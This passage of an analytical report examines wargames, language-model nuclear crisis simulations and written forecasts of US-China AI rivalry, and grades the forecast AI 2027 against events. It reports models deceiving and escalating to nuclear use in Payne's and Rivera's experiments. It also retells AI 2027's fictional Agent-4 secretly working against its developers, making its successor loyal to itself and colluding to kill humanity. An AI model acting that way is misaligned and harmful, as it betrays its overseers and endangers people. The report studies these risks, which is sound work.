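Singer and Cole openly want readers to conclude that, because of new technology, the Air Force's established ways of fighting "are no longer guaranteed to prevail against China", so its doctrine must change. The game therefore could not show whether existing doctrine would be good enough. Some of the prompts also assume their answers. One of the ten problems for players was "replacing human-centric planning processes with agentic workflows", which takes the replacement for granted. LeMay Center's *AFD 35 Discovery Guide* asks how drones will alter doctrine for air superiority, which assumes they will alter it substantially. On day 7 Haup's AI recommends autonomous aircraft, AI-enabled air defences and AI-enabled munitions.

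Other prompts were more open questions, such as how to balance centralised and decentralised control, and who may approve a strike when software selects the target. The story also gives players reasons to distrust AI. The war begins because a Chinese computer simulation wrongly predicts an American attack. When Haup asks his own AI whether China has tampered with it, the AI cannot rule it out.

At least one of the April wargame's lessons seems to predate the game. The LeMay Center's *Tested, Not Imagined*, an essay that in places still refers to the game as a future event, describes teams finding centralised command too slow and turning to "mission command", in which a commander sets the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The LeMay Center's later account reports that players wrestled with the same issue. It also draws the sensible lesson that a force with excellent strike aircraft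 can still lose if it neglects its bases and supplies. But the account gives no scores and does not say how often any strategy failed.

A military has good reason to rehearse against a strong enemy, because a doctrine that works against the China in this scenario should also work against a weaker one. However, money spent on defences against engineered bacteria that eat runways is not available for ordinary missiles. Chinese officers can also read the published materials, in which American players prepare to strike first. The exercise also gave those players no way to keep the war limited by holding back on day 6, because the day 11 instalment assumes that the strikes on the mainland took place.

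The Air Force would have learned more from a comparison. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* describes a game about Taiwan, also set in 2035, with about 60 participants. The Mitchell Institute, which organised the game, split the American side into two teams with different mixes of forces, and concluded that the Air Force could not repel an invasion under its current plans. Differences between two teams may still come from the players rather than their aircraft, and the institute belongs to an association that campaigns for the Air Force. The LeMay Center could test its assumptions about China in the same way, by having some teams face an enemy whose quantum computers did not work.

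### Intelligence Rising

The most extensive published record of people playing out an AI race comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that researchers began developing in 2018. They had run the first version, a free-form role play, 30 times when they published *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). They later gave the game firmer rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games of this structured version, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and totaling almost 200 hours.

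Players represent at least four competitors, typically the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. Each tries to develop "radically transformative AI" and to acquire the researchers, data and computing power needed to build it. An outside specialist interviewed the three senior facilitators about what they had seen, and the team grouped their answers into twelve patterns.

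Many of the patterns concern mistrust. Spying and cyberattacks were common, and theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most frequent events. Companies assured governments that they cared about safety while often neglecting it in private, and they usually sided with their own country's government. When players agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, which usually came only after a government stepped in, for example by nationalising its companies.

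The pattern most relevant to deterrence appeared late in the games, when players often formed an American and a Chinese bloc, and the bloc about to lose used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Anthropic expects a large lead to have the opposite effect, but the pattern fits Rendall and colleagues' argument that a government might attack before its rival gains a decisive advantage. In many games, who came first hardly mattered because several teams reached transformative AI at about the same time.

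Over the years, the facilitators became much more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept a Chinese "win", especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

Players did not have to deceive each other, so their frequent deception is evidence of how people behave under this kind of pressure. But the finding that disrupted chip supplies slow AI without stopping it probably reflects what the designers believed when they wrote the rules. The same may be true of several teams finishing together.

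The games also had no control group. All 43 began with competitors trying to build transformative AI, so they cannot show whether governments would choose to compete. The facilitators say that patterns "often" or "generally" occurred but give no counts, and they were recalling games from up to four years earlier. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which may have affected what players and facilitators noticed. A more informative experiment would be to secretly tell the American team in half the games that China was only interested in adopting AI. If that team raced just as hard, its racing would depend little on what China was doing.

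The players may also have been poor stand-ins for real leaders. The facilitators found that even American citizens struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties. People who find that hard are unlikely to portray the Politburo realistically. The facilitators' finding that China was generally more consistent than the United States in reducing risks therefore describes how the players imagined China.

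RAND's "Day After" exercises on AGI rely less on this kind of acting. RAND developed the format in the 1990s for nuclear crises. Players act as senior officials in an emergency that has already begun, then return to the present to decide what the government should have done beforehand. This can reveal, for instance, that nobody has the authority to shut down a data centre. The format is much less useful for finding out whether countries will race, because the organisers have already chosen the emergency.

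### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have begun to use language models in place of human players, who are expensive and tire after a few hours. A model can play hundreds of turns and generate a written explanation for every move.

An influential early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, lead imaginary countries while another model described the consequences of their decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the results. All five models showed a statistically significant rise in escalation early on. Peaceful actions were still more common than aggressive ones, but most models occasionally made a sudden violent or even nuclear attack. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training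 to suit human preferences, launched a full nuclear attack and gave the reason "I just want to have peace in the world."

Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes a passage saying that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts' and that changes in the scenario affected them significantly. Later writers sometimes drop the qualifier and state that models are more aggressive than people. The comparison with humans makes the study especially valuable, but the models in both experiments are now several generations old.

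In a larger experiment with newer models, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident.

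The models readily used deception, and all three crossed the nuclear threshold, though full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model ever made a concession or withdrew, even under severe pressure, though some reduced the level of violence.

The results of Payne's games depended heavily on a small change in the setting, whether a game had a deadline or was open-ended. By Payne's figures, Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won three-quarters of those with a deadline. Each model played only 12 games, so these samples are small. Even so, a researcher who had run only the open-ended games might have judged GPT-5.2 to be harmless.

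Two tests from August 2026 look more closely at how stable such behaviour is. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites earlier work in which rerunning the same crisis could change a model's decision. It therefore repeats each question, shuffles the order of the answers and adds sentences that frame the same scenario in different ways. It uses real countries and covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* notes that all of Payne's games were in English, and investigates whether associations in the training data for another language, such as Japanese, can make a model more restrained.

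These games seem to be weak evidence about how states behave. Payne finds support in them for classic theories of strategy, including Jervis's work on how leaders misread each other. But the text that language models learn from very probably includes those theories and many stories about nuclear war, so a model that behaves as Jervis described may be reproducing his ideas from that text. Actual leaders have also gone through many crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, whereas the models readily used them, so the models seem to be a poor guide to the decision that matters most. Payne argues that simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) does not claim that its models mirror human decision-makers or states.

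The games are much better evidence of what could happen if governments took advice from such models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nobody can yet verify that an advanced model will avoid catastrophic escalation. Two countries could sign an arms control agreement in good faith and still have AI advisers that pushed them to break it.

Language models may soon influence military planning through wargames too. The Air Force has asked companies for games in which AI agents play "every entity", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI*. Unlike AFD35, these games would be fast enough to repeat hundreds of times with different assumptions. But if the agent playing China never backed down, as in Payne's games, American officers could see the same behavior in every run and conclude that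 China itself would never back down. To check whether the behavior came from the agent, the Air Force would have to give some of the same games to human players, as Lamparth and colleagues did.

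## What do the best-known written forecasts say governments will do?

Written forecasts have no umpire or opposing players, so the writers decide every move Washington and Beijing make. Former OpenAI researchers wrote or co-wrote the two best known, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. Both works try to predict what will happen. Among the others, one assumes AGI is near or already here and examines who would gain, another recommends a treaty, and a set of British government scenarios describes five possible futures without saying which is most likely.

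### Situational Awareness (June 2024)

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is partly a forecast and partly a warning to American officials. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched the 165-page series alongside an investment fund for AGI after OpenAI fired him, so he stood to gain if investors believed him.

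Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on two trends in AI training. He estimates that the compute used grows by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year, and that better algorithms make training more effective by the same factor. Together, they make training ten times as effective each year, or 10,000 times in four years. He adds the gains from turning chatbots into agents and concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". He argues that hundreds of millions of copies of the AGI could then do AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

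Aschenbrenner expects the US government to respond late to advanced AI and then take charge of its development. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some form of government AGI project, because he thinks no start-up could handle superintelligence. The government would not need to nationalise the companies, since it could work with them much as the Pentagon works with large defence contractors. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) quotes him as calling superintelligence the country's "most important national defense project".

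He expects Beijing to compete hard once it understands what is at stake, and he thinks theft is its fastest way to catch up. In June 2024 he warned that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He argues that if China has the secret algorithms before AI begins to automate research, the United States will lose the lead it would need to spend time on safety.

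A government project might protect those secrets, but it could also make the competition worse. If Chinese officials saw the American government take over AI development, they would have much stronger evidence than they have now that Washington was trying to dominate them.

### AI 2027 (April 2025)

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell a mostly month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. They say they aim to predict accurately, and they don't recommend either of the story's two endings. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later, so they thought AGI would probably take longer than it does in the story.

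The plot depends on AI speeding up AI research, which Kokotajlo and colleagues measure with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain makes ten months of ordinary progress in algorithms every month. AI as a whole improves only about five times as fast, because algorithms provide about half of all AI progress and the other half, growth in compute, continues at its normal pace. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 50 in September 2027.

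In AI 2027, China enters the competition reluctantly because its leader distrusts software companies and prefers manufacturing. In mid-2026, hawks in the Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore AGI, and he brings Chinese AI research under state control. Almost half of the country's AI compute goes to a group led by DeepCent, and over 80% of new chips go to a guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. China still has only about 12% of the world's AI compute, so its spies prepare to steal an American model.

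In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027. They use an insider's credentials to copy it in small pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. The US president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind its American rival OpenBrain by August 2027. AI makes DeepCent's algorithmic progress 10 times faster than normal and OpenBrain's 25 times faster. At OpenBrain's speed, two months of work equals about four years of ordinary progress, so both governments treat a short delay as a military emergency. Washington tightens its chip controls and asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan. Beijing also proposes arms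 control, but American diplomats are not interested.

The story splits in October, when a committee of company managers and government officials must decide whether to stop using OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4. OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that the model is secretly working against them. The main argument for continuing to use it is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor to be loyal to Agent-4, and the president refuses a Chinese offer of a pause because the United States is winning. After a huge arms build-up, the two countries make peace in 2029 by replacing their AIs with a jointly designed one. The agreement is really a bargain between the two countries' misaligned AIs, and in 2030 the joint AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

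In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds weaker models that people can understand better. The US government uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to give OpenBrain other American companies' computing power. OpenBrain can then work more carefully and stay ahead. The story ends with a highly federal world government and people settling the solar system.

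In this story, China's main effect is to make a government-ordered pause look like surrender. Without DeepCent, OpenBrain would still want to automate research, because it is also racing other American companies. But the government could order all the American companies to pause, and by July 2027 some of OpenBrain's competitors are asking for rules to slow it.

### Trends, exercises and guesses in AI 2027

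Kokotajlo and colleagues base their account of technology in 2025 and 2026 largely on extending trends in compute, algorithms and test scores, and they call this part substantially better grounded than what follows. The same confidence should not extend to their political forecasts for those years, such as China's change of policy in 2026, because trends in test scores cannot be used to predict when a leader will change his mind.

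AI 2027 uses two forecasting models of its own for its 2027 predictions. The first estimates when AI will outperform the best human programmers, based on the length of programming task that AI can complete. That length doubled every seven months until 2024 and about every four months after that. The scenario depends on the doublings becoming faster still. If AI could reliably do one-hour tasks in March 2025, doubling every four months would bring it to 64-hour tasks by March 2027. That is less than two working weeks, whereas the scenario forecasts that AI will do tasks that take people years.

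The second model covers the steps from there to superintelligence. For each step, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated how long human researchers would need, then shortened the time to allow for help from AI. For example, if people would need ten years and AI made the work 20 times as fast, the step would take six months. Both the time and the speedup are judgments about research nobody has done. Kokotajlo's team thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story.

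The forecast's account of how governments and companies behave draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the exercises, the team had to decide what each side would do, and this gave it a better sense of the choices. But the text does not link events such as the theft or the committee's vote to particular exercises, so readers cannot tell how often players stole a model.

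The rest is the team's judgment. They call the goals they give Agent-4 a "best guess", and compare predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They wrote the race ending first, by asking at each stage what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they started with the outcome they wanted to reach, humans staying in control, and looked for the most likely path to it.

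### Superpowers and AGI (August 2026)

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists rather than predicting when it will arrive. He asks how it would change the balance between the United States and China, and calls his method "informed speculation".

Stokes argues that the first country to build AGI would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and it could fail. For example, if an AGI could do an engineer's job for $300,000 a year in a country where human engineers cost $150,000, the country would have little reason to use it.

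He identifies five ways in which AGI could move power from one country to the other. It could raise economic growth, increase a country's influence over the information people around the world see, or provide new military capabilities. It could also escape human control, or have political effects that weaken a country from within. The last two help explain how a country could lose power by developing AGI first, since it would also be the first to face AGI's accidents and effects on employment.

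Stokes is much less certain than Aschenbrenner about Beijing's aims. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for China but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

The choices facing the two governments change over four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. The second phase is probably the most tempting time to attack, because the rival is close to success but may still be stoppable. Stokes warns, however, that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or unnoticed. A government might attack too early, or learn that its rival was close to AGI only when it was too late to stop it.

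He wants Washington to have channels for discussing AGI with China and to hold an exercise to test when the United States might intervene to stop China from building it. He also thinks Americans should be ready to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which reverses the roles in *AI 2027*. At an online event, Stokes said that American agencies should begin working out what intelligence would justify espionage or military strikes on Chinese data centres. Such planning might deter a Chinese crash programme, but it could also make talks harder and lead Beijing to hide its research.

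### An agreed slowdown

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a very different sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, although it predicts that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did not act. In the story, American and Chinese action delays it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2027*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

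*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a deal in which each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure. The world then pauses all new training runs, probably with checks that chips are only running existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a joint system called Total Research Transparency, in which leading companies must publish their algorithms. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, write that the deal would ban runaway intelligence explosions and give the world about a decade to solve alignment and share out the power that AI brings.

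The plan would reduce the fear that drives a race, because each country could see what the other was doing. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as basically an arms control deal that frees each side from worrying that the other will cut corners. But the pause cannot stop every secret project, and the longer it lasts, the more time anyone cheating has to build superintelligence.

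Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan is also politically difficult, because it would attract Beijing by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. A supporter could reply that the United States would keep some of its lead because published algorithms do not come with chips. But China would have less reason to sign if the United States kept more of its lead.

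### Slower progress, seen from Europe

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the British Government Office for Science in June 2026, gives more attention to the possibility of slow AI progress. It combines six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes and how much nations cooperate, into five futures. It assigns them no probabilities, and it leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can test their own policies against each future.

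By 2030, AI outperforms people at only a minority of mental tasks in two of the futures, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". In two others it matches most people at most mental tasks, and in "Take-Off" it surpasses experts at almost everything. Slower AI progress is not enough by itself to make countries cooperate in these futures. Cooperation is moderate in Slow Burn but weaker in Open Frontier, and strong in one of the two middle futures but weak in the other.

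Rivalry is most dangerous in Take-Off, one of the UK government's five AI scenarios. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, the United States controls access to the best systems in this scenario, China is close behind, and an arms race pushes safety aside. None of the scenarios combines such fast progress with cooperation between the powers. The set therefore doesn't show that rapid progress causes an arms race, though an official could easily read it that way.

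*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), an earlier European set of five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, includes an alternative to rivalry. One scenario is called "Arms Race" and another "Diplomacy". In "Diplomacy", according to AI World's summary, worries about safety lead to international cooperation, but innovation slows and enforcement is fragile.

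Chinese writing offers a partial contrast. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, argues that AI risks cross borders and belong in high-level talks between China and the United States. It recommends this policy but does not forecast what either government will do. In the days after *AI 2027* appeared, many Chinese articles and videos about it concentrated on the technology and left out DeepCent and the race with the United States.

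### The forecasts compared

| | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* | *Superpowers and AGI* | *AI 2040: Plan A* | *AI Scenarios 2030* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed of AI progress** | AGI by 2027, superintelligence soon after | Superintelligence by December 2027 | Assumes AGI is near or here | Superintelligence in 2030, or 2040 with a deal | From a slowdown to a take-off by 2030 |
| **China's aims** | To compete for superintelligence | Reluctant at first, then a national push for AGI | Mixed, with AGI rising in importance | Willing to slow down under a verified deal | Vary; close behind the US in Take-Off |
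| **Role of government** | The US runs an AGI project | China merges its developers; the US supervises one company | Each must turn AGI into power | Both regulate AI together | British action left out on purpose |
| **Theft of models** | China is close to getting key secrets | China steals Agent-2 | The US should be ready to steal from China | Companies publish their algorithms | Not a separate uncertainty |
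| **Risk of war** | Serious | Strike plans and sabotage, but no US-China war | Higher, for several reasons | Secret projects could restart the race | Varies with cooperation |
| **Room for agreement** | After the US has a clear lead | China asks early; a deal comes late | Some, alongside rivalry | The whole plan depends on it | From common standards to very little |

### What they all assume

All five works predict that AI will keep improving, and even in Slow Burn it is more capable in 2030 than today. They also predict that the United States and China will make the most important decisions. In *AI 2027*, America's allies know little about OpenBrain's best models, and Russia tries to steal one and fails. Countries that control a supply chokepoint have almost no influence on these plots, although the Netherlands could delay a data centre by withholding machines, and South Korea could do so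 by withholding memory chips.

The more detailed stories also treat each government as a single decision-maker that understands its own interests. In *AI 2027*, U.S. officials tighten chip controls because they fear China, and Chinese officials want every chip they can get. But in 2025 and 2026, Washington licensed chip sales to China while Beijing restricted purchases. A forecast that accounted for lobbying, pride and trade bargaining would be much harder to write, because each government could do several contradictory things at once.

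OpenBrain's committee also knows that DeepCent is two months behind. Real officials would have only rough and conflicting estimates of the gap, and the committee's vote might have depended on which estimate it believed. Stokes comes closest to dropping the assumption that the gap is known when he warns that AGI might arrive without anyone noticing.

The forecasts can also affect the rivalry they describe. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance. An American official who found its account of China convincing might support a crash programme before China had begun one.

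## How plausible and well grounded are these forecasts?

Officials deciding how far to trust a forecast such as *AI 2027* need to check its coherence, evidence and accuracy separately. A forecast can be coherent, with every government acting on believable motives, and still rest on guesses. Good evidence for each step doesn't guarantee that the forecast will come true, and a poorly supported one can come true by luck.

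Critics have often treated the method and accuracy of these forecasts as one question. The University of Washington professor Emily Bender called *AI 2027* "Big Tech fan fiction", and Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a review of the forecast by MIT Technology Review. Both remarks are about method and don't address whether the dated claims in *AI 2027* came true, though it contains enough of them to check.

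### Why a detailed story persuades

Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, but often makes it feel more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper, which included a test of professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations during 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations, and their average was 0.47%. The second estimate should have been no higher than the first, because every future with both events includes the suspension. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

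If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, it falls to about 11%. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, so it is very unlikely to happen exactly as written. Its ending could still be fairly likely, because other events could lead to it. For example, China might obtain a leading American model through a hacker rather than an insider, or might catch up without stealing anything.

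*AI 2027* presents itself as "one of many possible futures", made concrete because claims about the future are often too vague to test. It therefore relies partly on the usual defence of scenarios, that they explore one path in detail and need not describe the most likely one. This defence is reasonable for a planning exercise, but *AI 2027* also states that its goal is predictive accuracy, which invites a stricter judgement.

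Picking the most plausible step at each stage, as they did, can miss the most likely path even if every pick is correct. Suppose Beijing has a 60% chance of joining a race and a 40% chance of staying out. If it joins, events can continue in three equally likely ways, so each of those paths has an overall chance of 20%. If it stays out, events can continue in only one way, so that path has a 40% chance. A writer who picks the more likely first step therefore ends up with one of the 20% paths and misses the 40% path.

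### Scoring AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers the claims for 2025, and the group revised the grades in August 2026. The table combines its findings with results from other graders and from the Pentagon's contracts.

| Claim in *AI 2027* | Due | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technology and business** | | | |
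| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | Mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% | Missed |
| The leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October | Late |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | Late 2025 | OpenAI was earning about $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| The largest company earns $38 billion a year | September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion | Far ahead |
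| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About seven months on Epoch AI's index | About right |
| A model is highly skilled at finding software flaws | Early 2027 | Anthropic reported this of Mythos by April 2026 | Early |
| **Companies and governments** | | | |
| The leading American company is 3–9 months ahead of the others | Late 2025 | The lead was 0–2 months | Wrong |
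| The leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disgruntled staff | 2026 | The graders doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI can | Behind |
| The Pentagon contracts directly with the leading company | Late 2026 | It gave four AI companies contracts in July 2025 | Early |
| China merges its AI projects and puts compute first | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it | Missed |

The graders express the numerical results as a pace, where 100% means that AI is advancing as fast as it does in the story. In February they put the pace at about 65%. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the graders sensibly averaged within each category first to keep those seven from deciding the result. This gave 58–66%, compared with 75% from averaging all fifteen predictions directly and a median of 84%. By August they put the pace at roughly 70–90%.

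One category, how much AI helps researchers, pulled down the February average. The graders had lowered their estimate of this help for early 2025, so their new estimate for the end of that year was close to their old one for the beginning. AI's help to researchers could therefore have grown quickly and still looked far behind schedule. When a critic raised the issue on the blog Second Thoughts, a grader replied that the low score mostly reflected the lower starting estimate.

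Independent grading gives similar results, which depend just as much on which predictions are counted. In April 2026, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) judged 27 of 53 predictions (51%) to be confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Excluding the nine that were not yet testable and the thirteen that were only "emerging", the success rate was 27 of 31, or 87%. The person who runs the tracker uses AI agents to gather evidence and approves each change of status by hand.

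According to the tracker, most predictions about capabilities were behind schedule, while those about security and the government's dealings with AI companies were ahead of schedule. For example, Anthropic's researchers reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, about a year before OpenBrain's Agent-2 shows such skill in the story.

MIT Technology Review reached a different conclusion in December, according to Newsroom America. It found the scenario largely correct on revenue, power use, data-centre spending, coding and hacking, but badly wrong on social, economic and regulatory effects. The two assessments differ partly because AI improved quickly between April and December, and partly because they differ on what counts as a political claim. A Pentagon contract with an AI company is much easier to predict than how the public, Congress or the labour market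 will react to AI.

### The November revision

On November 10, the forecasters concluded that AI was speeding up its own development five months earlier than in the story. Their main evidence was a report by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) says METR studied Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on a combined index of tests.

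METR then guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, or roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. On that estimate, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, compared that figure with the scenario to get the five months. They now expect an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

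The five-month figure is uncertain. METR estimates that progress is 1.9 times its old rate, but under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the multiple could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributes 80% of the speedup to AI but calls that share a guess, and the public version of the report omits the evidence for ruling out growth in training compute as the cause. METR would not be surprised if progress were only 1.3 times its old rate. In that case, the same 80% share would mean that AI multiplies the rate of progress by about 1.24. *AI 2027*'s numbers imply roughly that multiple for early 2026, so the story would again be ahead of reality.

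### The trouble with the timeline model

A forecast can be close to the truth even if the model behind it is poor. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model Kokotajlo's team had used to predict when superhuman programmers would arrive. Titotal mainly criticized an assumption about how fast the length of task AI can complete grows. In one version of the model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

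If the first doubling in the length of tasks AI can do takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, an endless series of doublings takes 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months, after which AI could do tasks of infinite length. On such a curve, superhuman programming arrives within a few years almost regardless of how good AI is today. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption that each doubling is faster than the last, and a few years of data cannot show whether that is true. titotal also pointed out that a graph the team had shared did not match its model.

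The forecasters accepted that the graph contained an error. The correction also affects how the forecast is graded, because actual progress runs at 1.04 times the pace of the corrected curve but only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty one. Lifland says in his defence that he never took the model's output at face value. The model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and he put his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he had not thought of.

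The group has since built a new model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that forecasting from task length has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what length would correspond to full automation of coding, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend will bend upwards. Their update added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue.

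All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But they chose the inputs for all three themselves, and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Less than three months later, the METR report surprised them. Even the most aggressive version of their new model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they now inferred. The new model seems to have been too cautious, although critics had attacked the old one for building in runaway progress.

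Their forecasts have moved a lot as a result. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original project and expected slower progress, notes in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that three of the forecasters moved towards its view during 2025. Two of them then moved back. Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the spring, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In August it moved to November 2027.

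A median that moves by two years in eight months is a poor basis for a policy that depends on the exact year, even though forecasters should revise their estimates when evidence arrives. The ranges are also wide. In August, Lifland gave an 80% chance that coding would be automated between June 2027 and October 2070, a 43-year range that a month-by-month story cannot convey.

### Most forecasters expected too little

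Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found *AI 2027* among the most accurate. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

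AI researchers did better but also underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but he still expected AI to score only 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

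Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen would have been about right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found a worse record among famous predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The failures include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are far too few to give a meaningful rate, and the site picks the most prominent claims, which are likely to be extreme.

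Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey from the start of 2025 in which forecasters overestimated a benchmark score but underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. They expected revenue to be about half of what it was.

### Machines are easier to predict than governments

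*AI 2027*'s clearest failure is its political forecast that China's leader would decide in mid-2026 to bring AI research under state control. The AI Futures Project's graders, who say they are not China experts, think they would probably have heard about it if that had happened.

The decision may only be late. If events run at 75% of the story's pace, fifteen months of story take twenty months, which moves the decision from mid-2026 to about December. At 65%, it would come around March 2027. *Qiushi*'s warning in November about an intelligence explosion shows that AI has the Party's attention, but Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek still compete with each other. If the decision hasn't come by spring 2027, slow progress will no longer be a good explanation.

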